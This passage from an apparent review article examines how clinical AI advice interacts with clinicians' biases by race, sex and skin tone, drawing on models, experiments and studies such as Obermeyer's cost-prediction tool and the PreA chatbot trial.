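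- When most of it is shared, the person and the AI should not be combined at all. The better choice is whichever of them is more accurate alone.

A perfectly rational person could never do worse by receiving more information, so the harm comes entirely from the double-counting. The proofs do not show how often clinicians make this mistake, but they suggest why its effects might be unequal across groups. If a group's records contain few test results, the AI has to rely mostly on notes the clinician has already read.

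### Accepting advice for some patients and not others

In the last row of the table, the AI is equally accurate for both groups, but the gap is larger than with no AI. Clinicians accept half of its correct warnings about group A and only a fifth of those about group B. Testing the AI alone would not reveal this inequality, which comes from how clinicians respond.

Some non-clinical evidence suggests that people are more likely to follow advice when it fits a stereotype. In an experiment on evaluating teachers, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. The same researchers found no general tendency to defer to algorithms, and a later version of the experiment with civil servants did not reproduce the effect of stereotypes.

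A clinician who behaved this way would readily accept a low risk score for a woman with chest pain and question a high one. In the formula, *c* would be higher and *s* lower for women. In an experiment on skin disease, an AI system with similar accuracy on light and dark skin widened the gap among primary care doctors, a result like the last row. Unequal acceptance is not the only possible cause.

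Removing race or gender from the AI system does not solve this problem and can make it worse. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, show why with a model of someone who starts with mistaken beliefs about two groups. In the earlier example, a clinician believes that 10% of men and 5% of women with a certain chest pain have heart disease, when the true figure is 10% for both. An AI that ignores sex gives a figure of 10% for patients with this pain. The clinician, who expected an average of 7.5%, may conclude that the disease is more common in both groups and raise the estimates to 12.5% for men and 7.5% for women. The average is now right, but the five-point difference remains. An AI that gave a figure of 10% for women would correct the mistaken belief, though one trained on biased labels might give the same 5% as the clinician.

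Gillis and colleagues also ran a lab experiment in which participants estimated people's scores on a math test from their age, gender and education. Each participant also saw the average score of similar test-takers. When that average combined men and women, participants gave women lower estimates on average, although women had scored higher. The difference disappeared when the average was specific to the test-taker's gender. The researchers describe these results as preliminary. They think participants misunderstood how education relates to scores among men and women, rather than being openly biased against women.

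### Retraining on assisted decisions

Once clinicians use AI advice, their decisions enter the records that developers may use to train the next system. In the model, retraining does not by itself create a vicious circle, although it is often why people fear one.

Suppose the second AI learns the assisted decisions perfectly, so it misses exactly the kinds of patient that clinicians missed with the first AI's help. Suppose also that the clinicians' own judgement and their response to advice stay the same. In group A, assisted clinicians missed 13.4% of patients, made up of 11% they would also have missed without any AI and 2.4% the first AI misled them about. The second AI therefore has *a* = 0.134 and *q* = 0.11, and the assisted miss rate rises to 16.2%. The table repeats the calculation for both groups, using the correlated case for group B.

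| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the first AI | 13.4% | 24.6% | 11.2 points |
| With the second AI | 16.2% | 27.2% | 11.0 points |
| With the third AI | 18.0% | 28.6% | 10.6 points |
| After many rounds | 20.0% | 30.0% | 10.0 points |

In both groups, the rate of missed disease gradually returns to what it is when clinicians work without AI. The next AI learns from the diagnoses clinicians record, which include their corrections of the first AI's mistakes but also their own mistakes when they rejected its correct advice. It therefore stops flagging patients like the ones they missed. The gap between the groups does not keep growing, but both lose the benefit of the first AI.

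Ordinary accuracy tests would not show that the AI's own miss rate in group A had risen from 10% to 13.4%, because the labels contain the same mistakes.

*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) gives a more general account. Each retrained version of a model improves if the people using it make better decisions than the model alone, and deteriorates if they make worse ones, until it reaches a stable level. The invented clinicians are in the deteriorating case, because they miss more patients with the AI's help than the AI misses alone. A company that knows only the recorded decisions cannot tell whether its system is improving or deteriorating.

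Sühr and colleagues also tested how people respond to models of different quality. They asked 1,408 people to choose items for a knapsack with a weight limit, a puzzle with a known best answer. People working alone under the same conditions reached 91% of the best possible value. People reached 89% with advice from a model that reached 72%, and 93% with advice from a model that reached 92%. From these results, the researchers estimate that performance would settle at about 92% after repeated retraining, close to what people achieved without help.

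Sühr and colleagues did not retrain a model on the participants' answers. Participants could also see the total value of their own solution to the puzzle and the model's, whereas clinicians often never learn which diagnosis was right. The researchers recommend having outside experts check diagnoses, or following up with patients, before using the diagnoses as labels. They leave the effects on different groups to future research.

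### When clinicians learn the AI's mistakes

The gap stays bounded in the retraining example because the clinicians' own miss rates never change. Those rates can change if clinicians learn from the AI, as seems to have happened with the volunteers who repeated an AI system's errors after it was removed.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied this kind of learning in experiments with 1,401 people. In the main experiment, 50 participants saw arrays of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each array was, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. They then trained a neural network on these answers, and it classified 65% of new arrays as "more sad".

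A new group of 50 people then did the task, first alone and then with the network's answer appearing after their own. The share of their initial answers that were "more sad" rose from 50% to 56% on average, and to 61% by the last block of trials. They gave these answers before seeing the network's answer to that array, so they had learned the bias rather than copied it. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no significant increase, partly because those answers were less biased. Participants also changed their minds in 33% of disagreements with the AI but only 11% of disagreements with a person.

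The network exaggerated the original bias because the training answers were unreliable. Participants had classified only 63% of the arrays correctly. When the researchers trained the network on correct labels with the same three-point bias added, it reproduced the bias without increasing it. When they used random labels with that bias, it classified every array as "more sad". If a system must pick one answer and has no useful evidence, it makes the fewest errors by always picking the more common one. A diagnostic system could do the same for a group whose recorded diagnoses are inconsistent. A risk score that reports a probability is less exposed to this problem, because it can report 53% instead of having to choose one answer.

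Another experiment, which concerned race and gender directly, asked participants which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32% of the time at first, and 38% of the time after seeing pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. Participants who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase.

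These experiments cover one cycle of the feedback loop. Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network on responses from people whom the first had influenced, so they did not show that the bias keeps growing. They also did not test how long the bias lasts. The participants were not experts, and they had little reason to trust their own judgement over a machine's after seeing 12 faces for half a second.

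The gap in the model would keep growing only if, in each round, the new AI missed more patients in group B than the clinicians it learned from, and the clinicians adopted some of its extra mistakes. For example, if each AI missed 1.2 times as many patients in group B as the clinicians did, and clinicians then moved halfway toward the AI's rate, their miss rate for group B would rise from 30% to 33%, then 36%, then 40%. With group A steady at 20%, the gap would double in three rounds. Patients who returned with an obvious heart attack might interrupt the process, but only if the clinicians who had sent them home found out.

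Learning from an AI that is more accurate than the clinicians instead reduces their errors. If clinicians moved halfway toward the first AI's miss rates of 10% and 20%, their own rates would fall to 15% in group A and 25% in group B, though the gap would still be 10 points. Glickman and Sharot likewise found that people judged the direction of moving dots more accurately after working with an accurate algorithm.

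In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), clinicians used a tool called AI Consult, which reviewed their work and showed a red alert for serious concerns. Over time, fewer of their visits triggered a red alert at the first check, which suggests they learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool pointed them out. But the alerts depended on what the tool classified as a mistake. If it missed the same signs of illness in women as the clinicians did, its alerts would not have prompted them to change.

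## Experiments that vary both the AI advice and the patient's group

To see how clinician bias and AI advice combine, researchers have to compare clinicians' decisions about two groups of patients, with and without AI advice. The gap between the groups without AI shows any bias the clinicians start with, and the change in the gap shows how the advice changes that bias. Only a few experiments make this comparison.

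### Biased advice on a crisis hotline

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, deliberately gave clinicians biased advice. They recruited 438 clinicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada, and 516 non-experts through social media and university email lists. Each participant read summaries of eight calls to a fictional crisis hotline, all about men having mental health emergencies. For each call, participants had to choose between sending medical help and sending the police. The researchers told them to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent.

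Participants read about the same emergencies, but the researchers randomly varied whether each man was Black or white and whether the summary described him as Muslim or did not mention religion.

Some participants received no AI advice. Others got it from a biased language model, which suggested calling the police much more often for Black and Muslim men, or from an unbiased one, which did not. To create the bias, the researchers trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on just 2,000 short example sentences.

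The advice also came in two styles. Some participants saw an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a flag warning of a risk of violence, or no flag if the model did not predict violence. The table gives clinicians' odds ratios for calling the police. The last column compares calls where the AI suggested the police or flagged violence with calls where it did neither.

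| Advice | Clinicians | Black men against white men | Muslim men against religion not mentioned | AI suggested police against AI did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102 | 0.84 | 0.85 | – |
| Unbiased instructions | 87 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 2.74 |
| Biased instructions | 90 | 1.54 | 1.49 | 2.82 |
| Unbiased flags | 80 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.57 |
| Biased flags | 79 | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

Without AI, clinicians did not call the police significantly more or less often for Black or Muslim men. The true odds ratio for Black men was probably no higher than 1.17, so a large bias against them is unlikely. When the AI gave biased instructions, clinicians had 54% higher odds of calling the police for Black men than for white men. For example, if they called the police for 30% of white men, they would call for about 40% of Black men. Non-experts had similar results, with odds ratios of 1.55 for Black men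 and 1.72 for Muslim men, so clinical experience gave little protection.

Comparing biased instructions with unbiased ones isolates the effect of the AI system's bias, because both give advice in the same style. A calculation from the published confidence intervals gives strong evidence that the bias changed how clinicians treated Black men relative to white men (P ≈ 0.005). The evidence for Muslim men is weaker (P ≈ 0.13).

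### Passing on a bias and multiplying one

The hotline experiment shows that an AI system can pass its bias to clinicians. These clinicians had no detectable bias without the AI's advice, so the experiment does not show that AI multiplies a bias clinicians already have.

Clinicians could have produced the racial gap even if they followed the advice equally often for Black and white men. As an example with invented percentages, suppose they call the police 30% of the time when the AI suggests medical help. With the odds ratio of 2.82 in the table, they would call the police about 55% of the time when the AI suggests it. If the AI suggests the police for 70% of Black men and 30% of white men, clinicians will call them for 47% of Black men and 37% of white men. That is an odds ratio of 1.5, close to the one in the experiment.

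Clinicians might also have accepted a suggestion to call the police more readily when the man was Black. That would be a bias in how they used the advice, in addition to the bias in the advice itself. The last column of the table combines the results for all the men, so it cannot show whether this happened.

Adam and colleagues acknowledge that their clinicians may have had a bias that the experiment did not reveal. The summaries stated each man's race outright and introduced religion with phrases such as "a practicing Muslim", so participants may have noticed this and been careful. A name, a voice or a photograph might have produced a gap even without AI.

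### Why the flags had less effect

Clinicians who saw biased flags showed no significant gap by race or religion. Adam and colleagues conclude that describing a risk, instead of recommending an action, lets clinicians keep their own judgement.

There is good evidence that clinicians followed the flags less than the instructions. Biased instructions to call the police nearly tripled their odds of doing so, while biased flags had no detectable effect, a difference much too large to be chance. The evidence that flags reduced the racial gap is weaker. The odds ratio for Black men was 1.54 with biased instructions and 1.12 with biased flags, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance (P of about 0.25, again from the published intervals). The evidence is stronger for Muslim men (P of about 0.03).

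Clinicians responded somewhat to unbiased flags. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians ignored the biased flags because the biased model flagged a risk of violence too often to be believable. If so, flags might offer less protection against a system whose bias is harder to notice.

Ignoring advice also has a downside when the advice is right. In the formula for the assisted miss rate, weaker advice would make clinicians less likely to accept both wrong suggestions (*c*) and correct ones (*s*). The researchers could not compare these effects in the hotline experiment because they measured how often participants called the police, not whether they were right to call. The decision was also not strictly medical, although the researchers compare it to a hospital deciding whether to restrain a patient or call armed guards.

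### Diagnosing skin disease without AI

In the hotline experiment, a biased AI system advised unbiased clinicians. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) instead studied physicians who were less accurate on dark skin and gave them an AI system that was about equally accurate on light and dark skin.

The participants included 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians. They looked at photographs from a set of 364 covering 46 skin diseases and typed as many as three possible diagnoses for each photograph. About a third of the photographs showed dark skin. The main analysis used the first ten diagnoses from the 296 dermatologists and 350 primary care physicians who completed at least ten and recognized a simple case of acne.

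Without AI, dermatologists included the correct disease among their three diagnoses 38% of the time, and primary care physicians 19% of the time. These figures are low partly because the physicians had only one photograph, without a medical history or a list of diseases to choose from. Both groups were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin, though for dermatologists the gap was statistically significant only for their first choice of diagnosis.

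The gap was much larger for some diseases. Dermatologists' first choice was correct less often on dark skin by 20 percentage points for Lyme disease, 19 for pityriasis rosea (a temporary rash) and 18 for eczema. The Lyme rash often looks like a red or pink bull's-eye on light skin but may be brown, black or purple on dark skin. Dermatologists did better on dark skin for lichen planus, an inflammatory disease, because its typical violet color is more common on dark skin.

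Familiarity seems to explain part of the gap. Primary care physicians who saw mostly or only white patients were seven points less accurate on dark skin. Two-thirds of all the primary care physicians said they had not had enough training to diagnose skin disease in non-white patients, compared with a third of dermatologists.

The physicians' next steps also differed by skin tone. For cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a cancer that can be fatal, both dermatologists and primary care physicians recommended a biopsy less often on dark skin. Dermatologists recommended more biopsies on dark skin for eczema and pityriasis rosea, which are usually harmless. Primary care physicians referred patients with dark skin to a dermatologist 4.4 percentage points more often, and those referrals could catch some of their mistakes.

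The photographs of light and dark skin in this experiment showed different people, so one set could have contained harder cases, a problem that a vignette avoids by changing only the patient's race. Three dermatologists checked the photographs, and the AI system did about equally well on both sets, but a photograph can be easy for a classifier and hard for a physician. The gap is therefore good evidence that physicians' accuracy was unequal, but weaker evidence of how much of the difference was caused by skin tone itself.

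### How AI advice widened the gap

After giving their own diagnoses, the physicians saw the AI's suggestion if it was not already on their list. They could ignore it, add it to their list or make it their first choice. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of two systems. The first was a real classifier, which was right for 58% of photographs of dark skin and 56% of photographs of light skin across the eight main diseases. The second was the same classifier after the researchers had corrected many of its mistakes, which raised these figures to 82% and 84%.

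Even the weaker system made doctors more accurate. With its suggestions, dermatologists' first choice was correct 36% of the time, up from 27%, and primary care physicians' was correct 22% of the time, up from 13%. But the gap in primary care physicians' accuracy between light and dark skin widened by five points. About a third of the photographs showed dark skin, so these physicians' accuracy must have risen by roughly 11 points on light skin and 6 on dark. The dermatologists' gap did not change significantly.

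Patients with dark skin therefore gained from the AI, but less than other patients did. Groh and colleagues propose that this may be because an AI suggestion makes a physician consider another disease, and general physicians may not know which diseases they can rule out on dark skin.

That would explain why primary care physicians accept more wrong suggestions on dark skin, but it does not fully explain why the gap grew. The researchers also counted a diagnosis as correct if it appeared anywhere on the physician's list, including an AI suggestion that the physician had added. A wrong suggestion cannot lower this score, because it only makes the list longer. The gap still widened by five points by this measure (P = 0.048), so correct suggestions must have helped less often on dark skin.

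This could happen in two ways. Primary care physicians may have rejected more of the correct suggestions for dark skin, which would lower *s* in the formula. Or the AI may have been right mostly on photographs of dark skin that the physicians had already diagnosed correctly, so it had less to add. The second is plausible because both the AI and the physicians tended to do well on textbook examples of a disease.

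When the button for making the AI suggestion the first choice was at the bottom instead of the top, fewer physicians used it, and primary care physicians' first choice was correct seven points less often. This effect is larger than the change in the gap between light and dark skin, but the order of the buttons did not significantly alter that gap.

### Whether a more accurate AI narrows the gap

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), a team that included Groh, interpret Groh's results as depending on the AI's accuracy. They write that the gap grew for primary care physicians with the weaker system but shrank for those with the stronger one.

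A more accurate system could narrow the gap by leaving less to the physician's judgement. If an AI were right for every patient and physicians always accepted its advice, there would be no gap. Physicians seem to give more weight to a system with a better record. Groh and colleagues compared responses to 236 photographs for which both systems made the same suggestion. Primary care physicians changed their list of diagnoses 54% of the time with the weaker system and 61% with the stronger one, while dermatologists changed theirs 40% and 47% of the time. The physicians did not know either system's overall accuracy, but they learned the correct answer after each photograph.

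Xu and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 153 primary care physicians, who each diagnosed 12 photographs with and without AI. They focused on four diseases for which earlier research had found lower accuracy on dark skin. The AI suggestions were right about 79% of the time. Some physicians also saw an explanation, such as a heatmap, similar photographs or a written argument from an LLM.

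Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct 11.5% of the time. AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The accuracy gap between light and dark skin fell from 4.6 points to 2.9, although the paper's discussion gives these figures as 4.5 and 2.7.

The paper describes this as a reduction in disparities, but the evidence is weak. With AI, the true gap could be anywhere from 7.6 points in favor of light skin to 1.8 points in favor of dark skin, so it might have grown. In a separate experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether a mole was melanoma, and their estimated gap fell from about 3 points to 1.7. Only the first estimate was statistically significant, but that does not establish that the true gap changed, because their confidence intervals overlap heavily.

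Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports the researchers' conclusion that clinicians recognized the AI's mistakes while non-experts were misled by them. The physicians did not become noticeably less accurate when the AI was wrong. But they were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy had little room to fall, and this result does not show that they would resist wrong advice about a disease they normally diagnose well.

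The experiment also did not test LLM advice that varied by skin tone. The LLM only explained the suggestions of a separate image classifier. That classifier's accuracy differed by 5.6 points between light and dark skin, and the researchers did not compare it with a more biased version.

### Google's skin tool

In *Race- and Ethnicity-Stratified Analysis of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Tool*, Way, Gupta and colleagues (2022) tested a Google system on 1,047 past cases from real patients. Twenty primary care physicians and 20 nurse practitioners read each case once, with or without AI. The researchers randomly chose which cases each clinician read with AI, so remembering a case could not affect the results.

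They compared each clinician's first diagnosis with the opinion of a panel of three dermatologists. With AI, agreement with the panel rose from 48% to 58% for physicians and from 46% to 58% for nurse practitioners. Agreement rose for every racial and ethnic group, by 8 to 12 percentage points when physicians read the cases and by 8 to 15 points when nurse practitioners did.

The AI system agreed with the panel on 67% of cases from both Black and white patients, but on only 59% to 62% of cases from other groups, including Asian and Hispanic patients. When clinicians used the AI, their own agreement with the panel became only slightly more unequal across groups. The difference between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement rose from 5.3 to 6.6 percentage points for physicians and from 5.2 to 6.0 for nurse practitioners.

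These small increases are not good evidence that AI made care less equal. Even if clinicians are equally accurate for all groups, the measured difference between the highest and lowest of several groups will almost always be above zero by chance.

Unlike Groh's physicians, these clinicians did slightly better for Black patients than for other groups, though the differences could be due to chance. The two results may be compatible. Way and colleagues grouped patients by self-reported race and ethnicity, which is only loosely related to skin tone, and the groups may have had different diseases. The dermatologists on the panel may also have diagnosed patients with dark skin less accurately, which would make the reference answers for those patients less reliable.

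### GPT-4 and the chest-pain film

Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same film of either a white man or a Black woman with chest pain that Centola's team had used to test whether seeing colleagues' estimates reduces bias. They recruited 50 physicians through Stanford University email lists and randomly assigned half to see the man and half to see the woman.

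The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions about triage, risk and treatment, and could use any reference except an LLM. They then received advice from GPT-4 and could change their answers. For the first two questions, everyone saw the same prepared text. For the other two, about drug treatment, the physicians could ask GPT-4 whatever they liked.

| Patient | Correct before GPT-4 | Correct after GPT-4 | Gain |
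|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 47% | 65% | 18 points |
| Black woman | 63% | 80% | 18 points |

The gains are calculated from unrounded scores. No group answered twice without AI, so some of the improvement could have come from answering a second time. That is unlikely to explain most of it, because clinicians in Centola's experiment improved little when they reconsidered the same film alone.

Goh and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 improved decisions without introducing or worsening bias. The two gains were almost identical, and the difference between them was not statistically significant (P = 0.88). But with only 25 physicians for each patient, the experiment may have been too small to detect a meaningful change in the gap. For example, if physicians' individual gains had a standard deviation of half a question, the margin of error would be about seven points in either direction, more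 than the five-point widening in Groh's experiment.

The gap in points barely changed, but the ratio of errors rose. Physicians made about 1.4 times as many errors for the white man as for the Black woman before the advice, and 1.75 times as many after it.

The Black woman's higher scores are the opposite of what Centola's team found. The researchers suggest physicians may have been more careful because someone was watching them on a video call. They also note that other studies have not found a consistent bias among physicians.

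Another possibility is that the physicians who saw the Black woman happened to know more. Only six of all the physicians (12%) first chose the right answer to the triage question, which was to send the patient to the emergency department. Even if all six saw the Black woman, that question would account for less than half of the difference between the two groups' scores. The rest must have come from the questions about risk and treatment. The treatment questions depend largely on knowing the evidence for particular drugs. Random assignment makes a large difference in knowledge unlikely, but it cannot rule one out with groups of 25.

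GPT-4 had little opportunity to introduce bias. The prepared text was identical for both patients, and GPT-4's suggestions stayed much the same when the researchers repeatedly gave it the case with and without the patient's race and gender. The experiment therefore tests whether physicians respond differently to the same advice about different patients, not what happens when an LLM gives worse advice about one of them.

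The advice can also change with the model. For the same case, by May 2024 ChatGPT sometimes recommended a stress test within two to three days instead of the emergency department. Physicians who followed that advice would have answered incorrectly.

Damon Centola, who also worked on this experiment, says in Reissman's *Generative AI Can Help Doctors Diagnose Patients* that the researchers do not know what would have happened if the physicians had shown more bias at the start. Harris and colleagues describe the experiment in their review of AI in cardiology but call AI's role in reducing physicians' bias uncertain.

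### Biased clinicians with a similarly biased AI

The most worrying combination is a clinician who underestimates illness in one group and an AI system that does the same. Adam Rodman, a physician at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, warns in the center's *All Too Human* (2024) that such a system could magnify clinicians' biases or make them more confident in those biases. His fear is reasonable, but no published experiment appears to have paired clinicians who have a demonstrated bias with an AI system biased in the same direction.

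No clinician experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied LLM advice by the patient's race or gender and measured the effect on clinicians' decisions. Evidence is also lacking outside medicine. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), which describes an experiment on parole decisions, notes that researchers know little about whether people and AI worsen or reduce each other's biases when they decide together.

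*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) varied the patient's gender but compared human reviewers with LLMs instead of giving the reviewers an LLM's advice. Changing the patient's gender or the style of the text affected the LLMs' answers more than the reviewers'. The reviewers also recommended more care at home and fewer referrals for cases that AI had written or reworded than for the original cases, perhaps because the AI versions left out or obscured important symptoms. An AI summary could therefore influence a clinician even if it contained no advice. The study did not test whether such summaries affect some groups of patients more than others.

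To test how clinician bias and AI bias combine, researchers would need one task on which clinicians reliably show a gap between patient groups and another on which they do not, with the same AI bias in both. Suppose clinicians alone miss 10 percentage points more disease in women than in men on the first task, and a biased AI creates an eight-point gap on the second. If the biased AI raised the gap on the first task to about 18 points, the two biases would add up. A larger gap would mean that they reinforce each other. A smaller gap is also possible, because the clinicians and the AI may miss some of the same women, and each missed diagnosis counts only once.

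Finding a reliable gap is hard. The same chest-pain film produced lower scores for the Black woman in one experiment and higher scores in the next. The test would also need many decisions. An 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point change in a gap would require about 660 decisions for each combination of patient group and AI advice. This assumes that clinicians make the wrong decision for about 30% of patients and that each decision is independent. With two patient groups, each seen with and without the biased AI, the total is about 2,600 decisions. Detecting a five-point change would take more than 10,000. Adam's clinicians made about 3,500 decisions, but these were spread over five groups.

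The table compares the experiments that measured clinicians' decisions with and without AI for different groups of patients. Gaps are in percentage points unless stated otherwise.

| Experiment | Design | Gap without AI | Difference in the AI between groups | Gap with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam and colleagues | 438 clinicians, invented crisis calls, race and religion varied at random | None detected (odds ratios 0.84 for Black men, 0.85 for Muslim men) | Biased version suggested police much more often for Black and Muslim men | Odds ratios 1.54 and 1.49 with instructions; no significant gap with flags |
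| Groh and colleagues, primary care physicians | Photographs of light and dark skin | About 4 lower on dark skin | Weaker AI 58% accurate on dark skin, 56% on light | About 5 wider with the weaker AI |
| Groh and colleagues, dermatologists | Same photographs | About 4 lower on dark skin | Same AI | No significant change |
| Xu and colleagues | 153 primary care physicians, photographs of light and dark skin | 4.6 | Classifier's accuracy differed by 5.6 | 2.9, too uncertain to show a change |
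| Way and colleagues | 40 clinicians, 1,047 past cases | 5.3 for physicians and 5.2 for nurse practitioners, between highest and lowest groups | Agreement with dermatologists ranged from 59% to 67% | 6.6 and 6.0 |
| Goh and colleagues | 50 physicians, one filmed case | 16 higher for the Black woman | Same prepared advice for both patients | 15 higher for the Black woman |

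## Evidence and legal duties once AI is in clinical use

The experiments so far used written cases, photographs, films or past records. Hospitals also use AI on real patients every day, but researchers have seldom measured whether this leads to worse care for one group. The most thorough study examined a tool that selected patients for extra care. The tool did not diagnose anyone, but the study is relevant because it also recorded what doctors did with the tool's scores.

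### A tool that predicted cost instead of illness

Many US hospitals and insurers run programs that give people with several chronic illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are limited, so software predicts who needs the help most. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used tools, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

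The hospital automatically selected patients whose scores were in the top 3%. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who considered whether the program would help. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to be selected. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and worse diabetes than white patients with the same score.

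The cause was label bias. The developer had trained the tool to predict medical costs, and Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The tool did not use race as an input. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, so checking them against actual costs would have revealed almost nothing wrong. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

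In the study's best-known result, Black patients made up 17.7% of those selected automatically and would have made up 46.5% without the bias. To get the 46.5% figure, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. They measured illness by the number of conditions each patient actually had in the year being predicted. No tool could know that number in advance, so a corrected tool would probably not reach 46.5%.

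A more realistic test was to train new tools on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each new tool scored highest.

| Label | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

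Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The new tool found more of the sick patients but fewer of the expensive ones, so a hospital that mainly wanted to save money might still have preferred to predict cost.

Obermeyer and colleagues told the manufacturer about their findings, and it repeated the analysis on its own national data from 3.7 million insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This calculation used past data, so it does not show who received extra care once hospitals had a corrected tool.

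### Whether doctors corrected the scores

Doctors who knew their patients could have enrolled more of the Black patients whose health needs the tool had underestimated. To see whether they did, Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who joined the program with simulated groups of the same size.

| How patients were chosen | Black patients | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
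| Actual enrollment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random from patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Worst predicted health, ignoring the tool's scores | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The paper concludes that doctors corrected a small part of the tool's bias. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference between actual enrollment and random choice was not statistically significant (P = 0.83). Doctors seem to have treated Black and white patients with the same score alike, which preserved the gap because Black patients with a given score were sicker.

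The patients who joined were also no sicker than patients chosen at random from those with similar scores, so there is little sign that doctors made up for illness the tool had missed. Doctors may have had good reasons for their choices that the data did not include, such as which patients wanted help or would benefit from it. Administrative rules also limited who could join.

After the study appeared, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum had developed the tool. According to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, they told the company to stop using the tool or provide evidence against the findings. UnitedHealth responded to the study by saying that the tool predicted cost well and that the doctor's knowledge of patients' needs was the most important factor in choosing them. At the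 hospital in the study, however, doctors had barely changed the gap by using that knowledge.

Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst, objected that the study covered only one medical center and that good practice would combine the score with other information. The manufacturer's national data showed the same bias in the scores outside that center but did not include doctors' decisions, so doctors elsewhere may have corrected more of the bias.

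### A chatbot's advice and doctors' notes

The experiments with planted errors suggest that clinicians often follow wrong advice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this among doctors treating real patients. The chatbot, PreA, uses a small OpenAI model to question patients for about three and a half minutes before they see a specialist. It then writes a report with the patient's history, one to three possible diagnoses and suggested tests.

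The trial included 111 specialists and 2,069 patients at two busy hospitals in western China. More than a fifth of the patients were represented by a relative or other carer. The researchers randomly assigned about two-thirds of the patients to use PreA. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for those who used it without help from staff and 4.4 minutes for those who did not use it. Both women and men had significantly shorter consultations with PreA.

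To see whether the reports had influenced the doctors, Tao and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the notes of patients who had used PreA from those of patients who had not. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.57, about what a coin toss would achieve with that mix of notes. The two groups also showed no detectable difference in the numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments.

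The result is a reason not to assume that clinicians follow wrong advice as often in practice as in experiments. Tao and colleagues overstate it, given several features of the trial, when they call it compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

The analysis used only 876 notes, and many were incomplete. In more than a quarter of the PreA cases, the doctor had recorded no diagnosis to compare with the chatbot's. The classifier also tested for an overall difference between the two sets of notes, and they would have looked much the same even if PreA had misled doctors about three patients in every hundred.

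The researchers had also made copying difficult. Doctors saw the report on the patient's phone and read it for an average of 15 seconds. A tool that inserts a suggested diagnosis into the hospital's record could influence doctors more.

Most importantly, the trial did not measure what happened when PreA was wrong. Doctors' recorded diagnoses matched the chatbot's in 67% of cases and rarely contradicted them. Most of the remaining notes were blank. The high agreement could mean that PreA was usually right or that doctors followed it. Unlike Cusacovich's experiment, the trial could not separate these explanations, because patients in the comparison group never used PreA, so there were no hidden suggestions to compare with their doctors' notes.

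The doctors' own opinions suggest that PreA had some influence on them. Of the 72 who found it useful for their decisions, 63 listed its diagnostic suggestions among its most valuable features. If the doctors did ignore the suggestions, they also missed any benefit from the correct ones. The trial did not report the analysis of notes separately for women and men, and 93% of the participants were Han Chinese, so it provides little evidence about differences between ethnic groups.

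An earlier test by the same team illustrates the danger of training AI on current practice. The researchers trained a version of PreA on recordings of 515 local consultations. With simulated patients, that version reproduced the doctors' omissions, giving no diagnosis in 30% of cases where one was needed. In the trial, they used the version without this training.

### How often makers publish results by race and sex

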